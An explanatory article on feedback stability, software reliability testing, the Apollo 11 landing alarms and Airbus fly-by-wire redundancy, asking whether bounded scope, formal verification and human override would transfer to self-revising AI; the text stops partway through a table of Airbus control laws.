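# Bounded scope, formal verification and human override in safety-critical automated control, and whether they carry over to AI that revises itself

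## Automated control and the three conditions

Automated control is the use of a device or program to keep a physical process where it should be without a person constantly adjusting it. Home heating, lifts, airliners, nuclear reactors and spacecraft all use it. People often attribute the good safety record of flight computers and reactor shutdown systems to three conditions: the computer had a narrow job, its makers proved the software correct, and a person could override it. That explanation matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because people now hold up the same industries as a model for AI developers. Unlike a classical flight computer, however, some AI systems change their own parameters, code or training.

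### Feedback and stability

Cruise control in a car shows the basic mechanism. The driver sets a speed of 100 km/h. A sensor measures the actual speed and passes it to the controller, the device or program that reads sensors and commands actuators. The controller compares the two speeds and adjusts the throttle, the actuator here, in proportion to the difference. The car is the controlled process. When the car slows on a hill, the difference grows, so the controller opens the throttle and the speed recovers. Engineers call this arrangement a feedback loop because each command affects the next measurement.

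Feedback can also make matters worse. If the throttle responds too strongly or too late, the car overshoots the set speed, the correction overshoots in the other direction, and the swings may grow. A system is stable if, after a disturbance, it stays near its intended state or returns to it. A stable system can still be unsafe. A stable cruise control, for example, will hold the car at 100 km/h even when it is about to hit a lorry.

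The standard tool for proving stability goes back to the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, who published it in 1892. The idea is to find a quantity that behaves like energy: zero at the intended state, positive everywhere else, and never rising as the system runs. For the cruise control, let x be the difference between the actual and the set speed, and suppose the loop shrinks that difference at a rate proportional to its size:

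dx/dt = −kx, with k > 0

Take V = x² as the energy-like quantity. Its rate of change is

dV/dt = 2x · dx/dt = −2kx²

which is negative for every x except zero. V therefore keeps falling, and x goes to zero with it. With k = 0.1 per second, a car that starts 10 km/h too slow is 3.7 km/h too slow after ten seconds. The useful part is that nobody had to simulate that run, or any other. One line of algebra covers every starting speed. It covers them only for the equation, though. On a hill so steep that the throttle is already fully open, the equation no longer describes the car and the proof no longer applies to it.

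### Why unstable processes leave little room for error

A car with a fixed throttle settles at a steady speed on its own, but a broomstick balanced on a palm does not, because any tilt makes it tilt further. Gunter Stein (2003), a control engineer at Honeywell, argued in a lecture he first gave in 1989 that unstable processes like the broomstick are quantifiably harder to control, and that no design method removes the difficulty.

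His argument rests on a result by Hendrik Bode about the sensitivity S of a feedback loop. At each frequency ω, S is the factor by which the loop multiplies a disturbance, compared with having no feedback at all. A factor below 1 means that feedback helps, and a factor above 1 means that it hurts. In words, Bode's result is that the logarithm of this factor, added up over all frequencies, comes to a fixed total. For a stable loop without unstable parts the total is zero, so every improvement at one frequency costs an equal deterioration at another. For an unstable process the total is positive, and deterioration outweighs improvement. As a formula:

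∫ ln|S(jω)| dω = π · Σ Re(p), with ω running from 0 to ∞

The sum is over the unstable poles p, the rates at which deviations grow on their own, and is zero if there are none. Stein compares the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but never get rid of it.

In theory the designer could spread the increased sensitivity to disturbances thinly over an endless range of frequencies. Real hardware prevents this because sensors lag, computers sample at a finite rate and airframes bend. Above some frequency, which Stein calls the available bandwidth, the loop no longer behaves precisely as designed. The ratio between that bandwidth and the speed of the instability is therefore what matters.

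The X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings, had an unstable pole of 6 radians per second in some flight conditions, so a small pitch deviation doubled in about an eighth of a second. Its bending fuselage and its computers' sampling rate limited the available bandwidth to about 40 radians per second. That is less than seven times the unstable pole, and Stein's rule of thumb is at least ten. From those figures and the performance the designers wanted at low frequencies, Stein calculates that any controller would amplify some disturbances by a factor of about 1.75. The best possible phase margin (the extra lag, expressed as an angle, that a loop can absorb before it becomes unstable) was 35 degrees, while the military standard required 45. Several design teams looked for an acceptable controller and found none. The aircraft flew because the authorities relaxed the specification for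 it.

The same calculation applies to a human controller. Stein puts a person's available bandwidth at 10 to 15 radians per second, which is why most people can balance a long stick but nobody can balance a very short one. Flying the X-29 by hand would be like balancing a one-foot stick, which he did not expect a pilot to manage for very long. Manual override therefore offers next to no protection in an aircraft of this kind.

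Actuator limits add a further restriction. In a simple unstable process, the deviation x changes as dx/dt = ax + u, where a is positive and u is the controller's push. If u can be as large as necessary, setting u = −kx with k greater than a makes V fall everywhere, as before. But if the actuator can push no harder than U, then once x exceeds U/a, the process's own drift is stronger than the maximum push, and V rises whatever the controller does. The system is therefore stable near its target but unstable beyond that boundary. Stein points out that limits on how fast an actuator moves have the same effect. He cites the prototype of the Swedish Gripen fighter, which crashed on landing in February 1989. Press reports at the time said that the hardware worked as designed and blamed control laws that became unstable when the control surfaces reached their maximum rate of movement.

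### Defining the conditions

Bounded scope is a fixed limit on what a controller does, how far and how fast it may move an actuator (its authority), and the conditions in which it acts. A system's operating envelope is the set of conditions for which engineers designed it and in which they showed that it works. The limit must be fixed because one that the controller can revise is only a current setting. A tighter limit is not always safer. Restricting authority caps the harm that a faulty command can do, but the U/a boundary shows that it also shrinks the region from which a sound controller can stabilize an unstable process.

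Formal verification is mathematical proof that a program, or a model of one, satisfies a specification in every case the model covers. The specification states precisely what the system must do. Testing, code review and certification by a regulator may be valuable, but they are not formal verification. A verified system can still be unsafe if the specification omits something that matters or if the model does not match the machine, as with the cruise control on the steep hill.

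Human override is a person's power to take over, stop or block an automatic action. Each of these depends on different circumstances, though people tend to speak of them as one power.

| Kind of override | What the person does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over | Replaces the controller's commands with their own | Skill, warning time, and a process that a human can control |
| Stopping | Ends the automatic action | A safe state that the process reaches without further control |
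| Blocking | Prevents an action before it takes effect | An action that waits, and a person who understands it in time |

An emergency stop button works well on an escalator because a stopped escalator is harmless. It would be useless on an aircraft in flight, which a person or an automated system must keep flying. Among forms of override, blocking an action in advance requires the most judgement, though the least speed, because the person must recognise a bad action from its description, before seeing any consequences.

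### Why testing cannot settle the matter

For life-critical systems, the usual target is a probability of failure between one in ten million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli worked out how much testing it would take to show, by testing alone, that a system meets this target.

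If a system fails at a constant rate of one in a billion per hour, the average wait for a first failure is a billion hours, or about 114,000 years on one unit. Ten units tested side by side would still need more than 11,000 years. Butler and Finelli use a rate ten times lower, one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, which gives 1.14 million years on one unit. They note that even this is too little testing, because an estimate from one observed failure has a very large error. Aiming for a test with no failures does not help much either. If the true rate is λ, the chance of t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). For a clean run to be good evidence of a rate below one in a billion per hour, a system failing at exactly that rate should have only a 5 per cent chance of producing one, which requires about three billion hours of testing, or 342,000 years.

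Finding and fixing bugs does not close the gap. Butler and Finelli took data from an earlier experiment in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as researchers removed six bugs. A flight controller handling ten inputs a second would need a probability of about 3 in 10¹⁵. Even if the trend continued perfectly, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing because the remaining bugs almost never cause failures.

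Bev Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the reliability levels that can be scientifically justified are "relatively modest". But Butler and Finelli calculate that software that receives one input a day, and can be tested at a tenth of a second per input, would need only 1.3 years of testing. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, shows that useful figures can be obtained in at least one meaningful case, though he doubts the method is always practical. Neither result applies to a flight controller that takes in data many times a second.

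All of these figures also assume that the program stays the same. Butler and Finelli observe that even more testing would be needed if the failure probability changed over a mission. A repaired program is, strictly, a new program, and the hours logged on the old one count toward it only if the change did no harm. This problem is mild for software that engineers update once a year, much worse for controllers that adapt in flight, and worse still for AI agents that rewrite their own code.

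Engineers therefore look for assurance that does not depend on waiting. Limits reduce the number of situations a controller can meet and the damage it can do in them. Proof covers cases that nobody will ever test. Redundancy, the use of several units where one would do, protects against hardware failures. Stein reports that even the best electronic equipment fails about once in 1,000 to 10,000 operating hours. With majority voting, a system with 2f + 1 channels keeps working when f of them fail. If channels fail independently, each once in 10,000 hours, the chance that two of three fail within the same hour is about 3 in 100 million, and the chance that three of five fail is about 1 in 100 billion.

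Redundancy makes a reliable machine from unreliable parts only if the parts fail independently, so it gives no comparable guarantee against design errors. Identical channels share any design error and produce the same wrong output at once, so voting cannot catch it. For this reason the X-29 carried three analogue backup channels with simpler control laws beside its three digital ones, and the Space Shuttle carried a fifth, dissimilar computer channel beside four identical ones. Different designs are surely better than copies, but how much better is hard to establish. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently at such low rates.

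### The call for AI to copy these industries

In October 2026 David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI, published an essay in *The Atlantic* titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026), Robinson had helped draft the company's preparedness framework (its policy on dangerous model capabilities) and had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. The essay calls for safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, quotes its call for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* explains that the aim is to keep an ordinary human error from leading to disaster.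 Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, also quotes the line "AI companies don't know how – but other people do."

OpenAI answered that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It also told reporters that it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring.

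Three weeks later, Akhil Bhardwaj drew a different lesson from nuclear power in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. He argues that AI companies are hostages of one another, because one firm's recklessness pushes the rest to follow and a serious accident would hurt them all. The nuclear industry had a similar problem and managed to regulate itself.

Both proposals concern how companies organise their work. Neither amounts to the claim that bounded scope, formal verification and human override made reactors and aircraft safe, or that they would make AI safe. Proposals for guaranteed-safe AI, which would require a proof that a system meets a stated specification, come closer to that claim.

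The testing arithmetic supports Robinson's complaint about trial and error. OpenAI's practice of "iterative deployment", as Reuters describes it, means releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems emerge. This is roughly the find-and-fix cycle that Butler and Finelli examined, and it cannot demonstrate very low failure rates in any useful time. That limit hardly matters for faults that do little harm and are easy to reverse, but it is a serious objection where a failure must not happen even once. The call for redundancy is weaker if the layers are copies of one model, or models with similar training, because they may well share the same faults.

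Whether the older industries have something to teach about AI that revises itself depends on what actually kept their systems safe. From the Apollo guidance computer onward, each case raises the same questions:

- Which of the three conditions were present, and in what form? For an override, could the person take over, stop the action or block it?
- What did each condition contribute, apart from redundancy, training, a forgiving process or luck?
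- What happened when a condition was missing, or was present on paper and failed in use?
- Did the condition depend on the controller staying the same after its makers had checked it?

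## The Apollo guidance computer and the 1969 landing alarms

The Apollo guidance computer had a tightly bounded scope and several forms of human override, but nobody formally verified its software. NASA flew one of these computers in the Command Module, which stayed in lunar orbit, and another in the Lunar Module, which landed. During Apollo 11's descent on 20 July 1969, the Lunar Module's computer overloaded five times, restarted itself each time and kept steering. The engineers who built the system explained the alarms differently from popular accounts, which credit the recovery to a scheduler that dropped unimportant work. The engineers also later found a separate fault in the throttle control that nobody had noticed during two landings.

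### A program woven in wire

The program occupied 36,864 words of read-only memory, each with 15 bits plus one for error checking. Factory workers wove the program by hand, threading copper wire through a tiny magnetic core for a one and past it for a zero. The contents could not be changed after manufacture, as Copps (1968) explains in *Recovery from Transient Failures of the Apollo Guidance Computer*. Everything that changed in flight had to fit into 2,048 words of erasable memory. Space was so short that some addresses served about seven purposes at different times, as the programmer Adler (1998) recalls in *Apollo 11 Program Alarms*.

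The computer's program was woven into its memory, so neither the computer nor the crew could rewrite it in flight. This is the strictest kind of bounded scope. People could still change values in erasable memory, and they needed to on Apollo 14, when a faulty abort switch sent a false signal that could have spoiled the landing. Don Eyles, who had written the code that monitored the switch, describes the fix in *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer* (2004). Mission Control radioed up a procedure of 61 keystrokes that made the monitoring code treat an abort as already in progress.

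People could block some actions in advance by withholding approval. Five seconds before the descent engine was due to light, the display flashed until an astronaut pressed PROCEED. Measurements from the landing radar entered the navigation only after both the crew and the ground had approved them. The crew could also abort the landing, but unlike an emergency stop, an abort required the craft to fly back up to orbit, controlled by the main computer or a much smaller backup built by another company, TRW. The commander could also take over part of the steering.

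The Apollo guidance computer ran all its software on one processor. Hal Laning, who designed the operating system in the mid-1960s, divided the software into jobs, each with a priority. The scheduler, called the Executive, always ran the waiting job with the highest priority and suspended the rest. A suspended job needs somewhere to keep its half-finished results, so every job held a "core set" of 12 words of erasable memory from its start until its end. Jobs that did vector and matrix arithmetic also held a "VAC area" (for vector accumulator) of 43 words. The Lunar Module's computer had eight core sets and five VAC areas, so it could hold eight jobs at once, at most five of them with VAC areas.

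Laning could have given each function a fixed slice of time instead. Eyles calls that arrangement brittle, because it breaks down completely as soon as one function overruns its slice. With Laning's more flexible design, however, nobody could work out in advance exactly what would run when.

### Restarting in the middle of a landing

About a year before Apollo 11, the programmers were asked to write the landing software so that the computer could be switched off and on again without interrupting the descent. The concern was a temporary hardware fault. The computer moved nearly 100,000 words a second between its registers and memory. At one error in 10¹¹ transfers, which Copps considered good for the time, that meant an error about every 280 hours. Disturbances in the power supply were an additional risk.

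Six detection circuits watched for trouble, such as a memory word that failed its error check, a drop in voltage or a program that had stopped checking for new jobs. When one of them tripped, the hardware forced the processor to a fixed address, where the restart software did the following:

1. It put the outputs into a known state, since the hardware had just cleared them all, and set the engine command to match what the engine should be doing.
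2. It emptied the queues of jobs and timed tasks.
3. It read a stored pointer for each of five groups of programs. Each pointer existed in duplicate, so that the software could check one copy against the other.
4. It resumed each group from the last restart point that the group had passed.

Going back to an earlier point is risky if the program has already done part of the work. Eyles gives a small example, in which the aim is to add 1 to a number X:

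```
NEW_X = X + 1
register waypoint
X = NEW_X
```

Suppose X is 5. If the computer restarts before it reaches the waypoint, X is still 5, and repeating the first line gives 6 again. If it restarts after the waypoint, it resumes at the third line and copies the same 6 into X, however many times it restarts. If the program instead used a plain instruction to add 1 to X, a restart just after it would make the program repeat the addition, and X would become 7.

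The restart code and the instructions that updated the pointers took 1,382 words, about 4 per cent of the fixed memory. Programmers did not protect functions they judged dispensable, so a restart dropped them.

Copps acknowledged that the scheme assumed the erasable memory was still intact, which was likely after a brief loss of voltage but unlikely if a program had been running out of control for some time. By August 1968 the computers had flown for more than 25 hours without a transient failure to test the scheme. But Copps already listed an overloaded Executive among the problems that a restart would probably cure. The Executive raised an alarm and forced a restart if it had no free core set (alarm 1202) or no free VAC area (alarm 1201).

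### Where the computing time went

The extra load came from the rendezvous radar, which the Lunar Module would need to find the Command Module after leaving the Moon. Before the descent, the crew followed their checklist and set the radar to a mode in which the computer did not control it. In that mode, the sensors on the radar antenna took their reference signal from one electronics box, while the circuits that read them took theirs from the computer's side. An interface document required the two signals to have the same frequency but did not require them to be in step. No angle matched the signals the circuits received, so they sent correction pulses to the computer almost continuously.

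The timing mismatch may not be the main cause. Mike Stewart, who led the restoration of an Apollo guidance computer, reports that initial tests on real Apollo hardware point to a voltage difference between the two references, 28 volts against 15, as the key contributor on Apollo 11. He was commenting in *We found an undocumented bug in the Apollo 11 guidance computer code*, an online discussion opened by henrygarner (2026).

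The effect on the computer is not in dispute. Each pulse made it add to or subtract from a counter, which used one memory cycle of 11.72 microseconds. The antenna had two angles, and each counter received up to 6,400 pulses a second:

2 × 6,400 × 11.72 microseconds = 0.15 seconds in every second

This calculation comes from *Exegesis of the 1201 and 1202 Alarms* (1969), a letter to NASA from George Cherry, who directed the Lunar Module software project at the MIT Instrumentation Laboratory. He sent it two weeks after the landing. The laboratory had foreseen that some unknown source might take computing time, so it had adjusted the landing software until the computer could lose 10 per cent of its time without an alarm. The radar usually took about 15 per cent.

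Guidance ran in two-second cycles. At the start of each cycle, a timer triggered a reading of the accelerometers and a request for a long job called SERVICER. SERVICER updated the craft's position and speed, computed the guidance, commanded the throttle and attitude, and refreshed the display, in that order. A margin of 10 per cent left 0.2 seconds spare in each cycle, but the pulses took 0.3. SERVICER was therefore still running when the timer requested the next run. The new run took a fresh core set and VAC area while the old one kept its own, and soon none were left.

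### The five alarms

| Seconds after ignition | Alarm | Running beside the basic guidance | After the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 316 | 1202 | Display comparing radar and computed altitude | Display gone, overload over |
| 356 | 1202 | The same display, called up again | Display gone, overload over |
| 552 | 1201 | Landing-site selection | Backlog gone, load unchanged |
| 578 | 1202 | Landing-site selection | Backlog gone, load unchanged |
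| 594 | 1202 | Landing-site selection | Backlog gone, load unchanged until Armstrong changed mode |

The 1202 alarms at 316 and 356 seconds came while the craft was braking from orbital speed. Buzz Aldrin had called up a display of the difference between the radar's altitude measurement and the altitude computed by the navigation software. The display took enough extra computing time to overload the computer. The restart discarded the unfinished copies of SERVICER and kept only the latest. It also ended the display, which the programmers had not protected against restarts, so the load fell back below the limit. When Aldrin called the display up again, another alarm followed about ten seconds later, and he noticed the connection and reported it.

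At 506 seconds, about 7,400 feet above the surface, the computer entered the phase in which the astronauts could see the landing site ahead and shift it with a hand controller. The programmers had protected this function, so every restart restored it along with the guidance. According to Eyles, the essential software alone now left a margin of less than 10 per cent. Each restart cleared the backlog, but it built up again at once, so three alarms came within about 40 seconds.

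People had to decide whether to continue, and they had prepared for it. Steve Bales, a 26-year-old guidance officer in Houston, had recently taken part in a review of the computer's alarms, which classed 1202 as acceptable unless it came too often or the craft left its trajectory. With support from Jack Garman of NASA and Russ Larson of MIT, Bales answered "go", though the first answer took half a minute to reach the crew. The programmers listening in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had no time to contribute. If Bales had needed to work out what the alarm code meant from scratch, his decision about whether to abort would have been close to a guess.

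At 603 seconds, about 650 feet up, Neil Armstrong saw that the automatic landing would end just short of a crater surrounded by large rocks. He switched the autopilot to a mode in which his joystick set how fast the craft turned. Twelve seconds later he began to control the descent rate with a toggle switch, each flick changing it by one foot per second. Because the computer no longer had to steer towards a chosen site, its load fell, and the remaining two minutes and twenty seconds passed without an alarm.

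Armstrong took over only partly. He wanted to clear the rocks, and doing so also happened to reduce the load on the processor. The computer still turned his joystick movements into jet firings and ran the engine throttle. If it had failed altogether, he could not have landed by hand, and the backup computer was there for aborts. The alarms had also taken up time the crew needed to judge where to land. Armstrong said afterwards that they had not studied the landing site because their attention had mostly been inside the cockpit.

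### The scheduler did not drop jobs

In the popular account, the computer recognised that guidance was important and dropped the low-priority work. *A bug on the dark side of the Moon* (Garner, April 2026) repeats this account. Adler gives part of the same account, remembering the core sets filling up with mistaken jobs to process rendezvous radar data.

The 1969 letter from the MIT Instrumentation Laboratory contradicts both versions. It lists every job that could run during the landing, and none of them processed rendezvous radar data, because the radar pulses took up memory cycles directly without creating jobs. The core sets filled with copies of SERVICER, the landing guidance job. SERVICER normally ran at priority 20, the lowest on the list and the same as a job that served the display. Interpreting keystrokes and running Aldrin's altitude display had priority 30, and reading the landing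 radar had 32. Short jobs that needed a quick response ran first, and the long guidance job used the remaining time.

A scheduler that dropped the lowest-priority job would therefore have dropped the landing guidance, as Stewart points out in the discussion started by henrygarner. According to Cherry's letter, the laboratory had considered and rejected such a scheduler because it might drop a job that was low in priority but crucial, and the Executive "should not make a decision to abort or kill a job". Programmers had listed what would survive a restart long before the flight, and the computer only followed their list. Cherry admitted that a programmer might forget to include something crucial.

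The restarts did not remove every danger either. Allan Klumpp, who designed the landing guidance equations, later found that if the loss of computing time was intermittent, the computer could resume an old, half-finished SERVICER job before any restart had cleared it. That job might then send the autopilot an out-of-date attitude command. Apollo 11 flew without Klumpp's correction, which was ready for Apollo 13.

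The immediate fixes were to change the checklist and to have the next version of the program hold the radar counters at zero whenever the radar was not under computer control. Eyles and others went further and built a version in which the two-second cycle could stretch under load, so that a new SERVICER began only after the old one had finished. It worked in tests and tolerated very high losses of computing time. Cherry had noted that a varying cycle would make it harder to verify that the control loops were stable. With few missions left, NASA's software control board refused major changes to the landing software, and the new version never flew.

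### A throttle on the edge of instability

After Apollo 12, an engineer at Grumman, which built the Lunar Module, noticed that the engine's thrust had oscillated by about a quarter of its value, peak to peak, late in both the Apollo 11 and Apollo 12 landings. The cause was partly mechanical. The accelerometers sat about four feet in front of the craft's centre of mass, so quick pitching moved them in a way that looked like vertical motion.

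The larger problem was in the control loop. The computer commanded each throttle change partway between two accelerometer readings, so the next reading showed only part of the effect. Without a correction, the program would have treated the shortfall as weak thrust and commanded more. The size of the correction depended on the engine's response lag, which the interface document gave as 0.3 seconds. Eyles tried different corrections in a simulation that used this figure, found that the throttle oscillation nearly disappeared at 0.2 seconds, and kept that value.

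The real engine responded much faster, so most of the delay the program corrected for did not exist. The engine's makers had improved it, but nobody had updated the document. NASA's *LM descent engine time constant* (1970) reported a TRW analysis, based partly on the engine's qualification tests, that put the response time between 0.05 and 0.08 seconds.

Sorensen (1970), in *Linear Stability Analysis of LM Rate-of-Descent Guidance Equations*, calculated how close the loop had come to instability. In the final phase the throttle loop acted once a second, and each cycle multiplied whatever error was left by a factor r:

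error after n cycles = rⁿ × initial error

The error shrinks if the size of r is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. With the documented lag, the largest factor had a size of about 0.5. With a lag of 0.075 seconds, it was about −0.83, and the minus sign means that the thrust alternated between too high and too low. At 0.5, an error of 1,000 pounds of thrust shrinks to about 1 pound in ten seconds. At −0.83, about 155 pounds remain, and each new pitching movement adds more. Sorensen also found that the factor's size would have exceeded 1 if the computer had issued its throttle commands less than a tenth of a second after reading the accelerometers.

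Klumpp found that if the program had corrected for the full 0.3 seconds in the document, the loop would have been unstable and the engine would have swung between minimum and maximum thrust. Eyles concludes that Apollo 11 would have had to abort, and invites someone with no personal stake to check the mathematics. Sorensen did not calculate that case, but he found that removing the correction made the loop far more stable, which is consistent with Klumpp's result.

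This episode is awkward for formal verification because the program worked only as a result of its author departing from a specification that contained the wrong number. Anyone proving the code against the interface document would have found the 0.2, reported it as an error and replaced it with 0.3. An override would also have been of little use, because switching the throttle to manual on Apollo 11 ended the automatic guidance. NASA removed that restriction before Apollo 13.

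Wrong data had already disrupted one flight. In January 1968, on an uncrewed test of the Lunar Module in Earth orbit, code that monitored for engine failure shut down a healthy engine after a few seconds. Shortly before launch, engineers worried about a leaking valve had decided to let the fuel in later than usual, so thrust built up slowly. Nobody told the programmers, who could easily have made the code wait longer for thrust. Human override worked well on that flight. Controllers in Houston turned the computer off and achieved the main objectives from the ground, though they had no crew to protect and no landing to complete within minutes.

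### Tested, simulated and reviewed, but not proved

The laboratory tested the software extensively. One simulator combined a real guidance computer with models of the spacecraft, and its control panel had a button that forced a restart. The programmers sometimes pressed it at random, almost hoping to expose another bug. Copps reports that 40 per cent of program testing included restarts.

None of this was formal verification. Garner found no published proof, model checking or static analysis (automatic examination of code without running it) of the flight program. Copps describes early plans for a "Restart Analyzer" that would have searched the code for violations of the restart rules. One obstacle was that nobody had yet managed to write down conditions sufficient to make a program safe to restart, so there was no specification of restart safety to prove the code against.

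Simulation covered only what people had thought to include. Cherry wrote that the laboratory's simulator would have revealed the overload if it had reproduced the radar pulses. Some engineers knew about the radar interface's odd behaviour, and many others knew how losing 15 per cent of the computer's time would affect the landing program, but they "never got together on the subject". Among other remedies, he proposed having hardware specialists read the crew's checklist, a step that could have prevented the alarms.

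More than half a century later, Garner and colleagues at the software company JUXT tried a method closer to formal specification. They used the AI model Claude and their own specification language, Allium, to condense 130,000 lines of Apollo code into 12,500 lines of specifications. One of these described a lock that a routine must take before adjusting the gyroscopes and release afterwards, so that two routines can't adjust them at once. Claude traced the paths through the code and found one that did not release the lock. If the crew clamped the gyroscope platform during an adjustment, the program left through a general exit routine that lacked the two instructions needed to release it. Later adjustments would then wait indefinitely.

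The bug was real, but Apollo engineers had already found it, contrary to the claim that everyone had missed it for 57 years. Stewart replied in the henrygarner discussion that they had discovered it while testing a version of the Command Module software, recorded it as anomaly L-1D-02 and corrected it between Apollo 14 and Apollo 15. *Luminary 1D Program Notes* (Larson, 1970), dated 10 July 1970, supports this account. It warns that clamping the platform during an adjustment may cause repeated core set alarms, and it lists the keystrokes for recovery.

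Those alarms also undermine Garner's story of how the fault might have stranded Michael Collins, alone in the Command Module, with gyroscopes that had stopped responding without warning. According to Stewart, restarting the alignment program would have cleared the lock. Another participant in the discussion found that JUXT's demonstration script printed a message reporting the expected deadlock without producing one, and supplied a version that ran on an emulator. Garner has since corrected the article.

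JUXT searched for faults and proved nothing about the program as a whole. Because JUXT derived the specifications from the code, they could reveal a path that was inconsistent with the others, but not a mistaken assumption that all the code shared. A proof that every path released the lock would have caught this bug, but it would not have prevented the problems with the radar pulses, which came from hardware outside the program, or with the engine lag, where the document itself was wrong.

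### The same computer in an aircraft

On 25 May 1972 NASA flew an Apollo guidance computer in an F-8 Crusader, a navy jet fighter from which engineers had removed the mechanical linkages between the pilot's controls and the control surfaces. The digital computer had a single channel, so one hardware failure could have disabled it. Restart protection would not have been enough, because it handled temporary faults and assumed that the hardware still worked. Like the X-29, the aircraft therefore carried three analogue backup channels. Airliners later extended this kind of electronic control by using several digital computers. Human takeover had already changed in the F-8, because without the linkages a pilot who no longer trusted the computer could switch to simpler electronics but could not fly without any electronics.

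## Airbus fly-by-wire airliners

The Airbus A320 entered service in 1988 with digital computers between the pilot and the control surfaces, an arrangement NASA had tried in the F-8. The computers have a fixed job, but within it they can move a surface through its full range. Airbus proved certain properties of the computers' programs, but never the behaviour of the whole system. In normal operation the computers limit the pilot, which partly reverses the usual human override. Two failures, on a Qantas flight in 2008 and a JetBlue flight in 2025, exposed weaknesses in sensor data and in a software update.

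### From sidestick to control surface

On older airliners, rods, cables and pulleys carried the pilot's movements to the hydraulic actuators. Airbus replaced most of them with wires and computers, hence the name fly-by-wire. The pilot steers with a sidestick, a small joystick beside the seat. Briere, Favre and Traverse, three of the system's designers, explain in *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft* (2001) that the stick's position represents the result the pilot wants rather than the angle of a control surface. In pitch, that result is a load factor n, the ratio of the wings' lift to the aircraft's weight, which is 1 in level flight.

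Suppose the pilot pulls back gently, asking for a load factor of 1.2:

1. The flight-control computers read the stick's position and convert it into a demand for 1.2.
2. They compare the demand with the aircraft's actual motion. That information comes from accelerometers, rate gyros and three air data and inertial reference units (ADIRUs), which supply airspeed, altitude, attitude and angle of attack, the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air.
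3. From the difference they calculate a new position for the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that pitch the nose up or down.
4. An electrical signal opens a valve, and hydraulic pressure moves the elevators.
5. The sensors measure the response, and the cycle repeats.

The flight path then curves upwards at a rate of g(n − 1)/V, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and V is the speed. At a cruising speed of 240 metres per second, that is about half a degree per second. This is the same kind of feedback loop as cruise control, and the pilot chooses the target. When the autopilot is on, it sends its own targets to the same flight-control computers.

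Human override also depends heavily on how stable the designers kept the airframe. Moving an airliner's centre of gravity backwards reduces drag but makes the aircraft less stable. Briere and colleagues estimated that going beyond a certain limit would bring no significant gain, so they stopped there. As a result, pilots can fly an A320 without artificial stabilisation, using a mechanical back-up that links the cockpit to the rudder and the adjustable tailplane. The X-29 was too unstable for any pilot to fly for long without artificial stabilisation.

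In slides for a Paris meeting, Traverse (2003) describes the back-up as a way to keep flying safely while the crew restart the main computers or the electrical supply. Airbus took no credit for it in certification, so the main system had to meet its safety target without it.

### Five computers of two designs

Five computers share flight control on an A320: two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) and three spoiler and elevator computers (SECs). Ailerons roll the aircraft, and spoilers are panels on top of the wing that reduce lift. All five computers run at once, but only one controls each function while others stand by. One computer is enough to fly the aircraft safely.

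Each computer checks itself using two separate channels, each with its own processor, memory, power supply and software. The command channel moves the surface, while the monitoring channel independently calculates what the surface should be doing. If the two differ by more than a set threshold for longer than a set time, relays cut the computer's outputs and a standby computer takes over.

Setting those thresholds too tight would let small differences between sensors disconnect healthy computers, while setting them too loose would let real errors reach the control surfaces. Briere and colleagues therefore assessed how errors too small or brief to detect would affect the aircraft's handling and structure. A monitoring channel can also fail silently, leaving its partner unchecked, so each computer tests itself when it powers up, at least once a day.

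Airbus had different teams build the ELACs and the SECs, with different microprocessors and functional specifications, so that one design error would not disable all five computers. The two channels of each computer also run different programs, so the A320 carries four software packages. The SECs are deliberately simpler, with fewer functions and fewer ways to go wrong.

This dissimilarity has been useful in service. Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris report in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* that an A320 lost both ELACs in flight when the air conditioning failed and the temperature rose. One batch of the computers contained a component whose temperature range did not quite match the specification. On an A340, an unusual failure of a single component temporarily disabled the logic of all three primary computers, the equivalent of the A320's ELACs. More copies of the same computer might well have failed in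 the same way.

### What one failure in a billion hours requires

Aviation rules require any catastrophic combination of failures to be "extremely improbable", meaning no more than one in a billion flight hours. The rules for flight controls also require that no single failure, including a jammed control surface, be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

Good electronics fail once in 10,000 hours at best, according to Stein. If failures are independent, the chance that two given computers fail within the same hour is one in 100 million, ten times the limit of one in a billion. For three computers it is one in a trillion, which is well within the limit. Traverse and colleagues likewise say that three pitch-control computers would meet the safety objectives for the A340-600, and that Airbus added a fourth so that airlines could take off with one out of order.

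The calculation covers only hardware. Briere and colleagues assess design errors qualitatively, because nobody can give a defensible failure rate for a mistake in a specification. To guard against such errors, Airbus relies on dissimilarity and a strict development process. The flight-control computers' software is at level A, the most demanding of the five levels in DO-178, the aviation software standard.

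Service experience cannot fill this gap either. By 2006 the fly-by-wire family had flown more than 40 million hours. Even if there had been no catastrophic flight-control failures in that time, the record would show, at 95 per cent confidence, only that the rate was below about one per 13 million hours, and the target is 75 times stricter.

### Three control laws, and who limits whom

A control law is the rule that turns stick movements and sensor readings into movements of the aircraft's control surfaces. The more elaborate laws need sensor data from at least two independent sources that agree. When sensors fail, the computers switch to simpler laws and warn the crew. Pilots call the three levels, from most elaborate to simplest, normal, alternate and direct law.

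| Law | ADIRUs available | What the stick commands in pitch | What keeps the aircraft within safe limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Three | Load factor | Limits built into the law |
| Alternate | One, partly checked against other sensors | Load factor | Warnings to the pilot |
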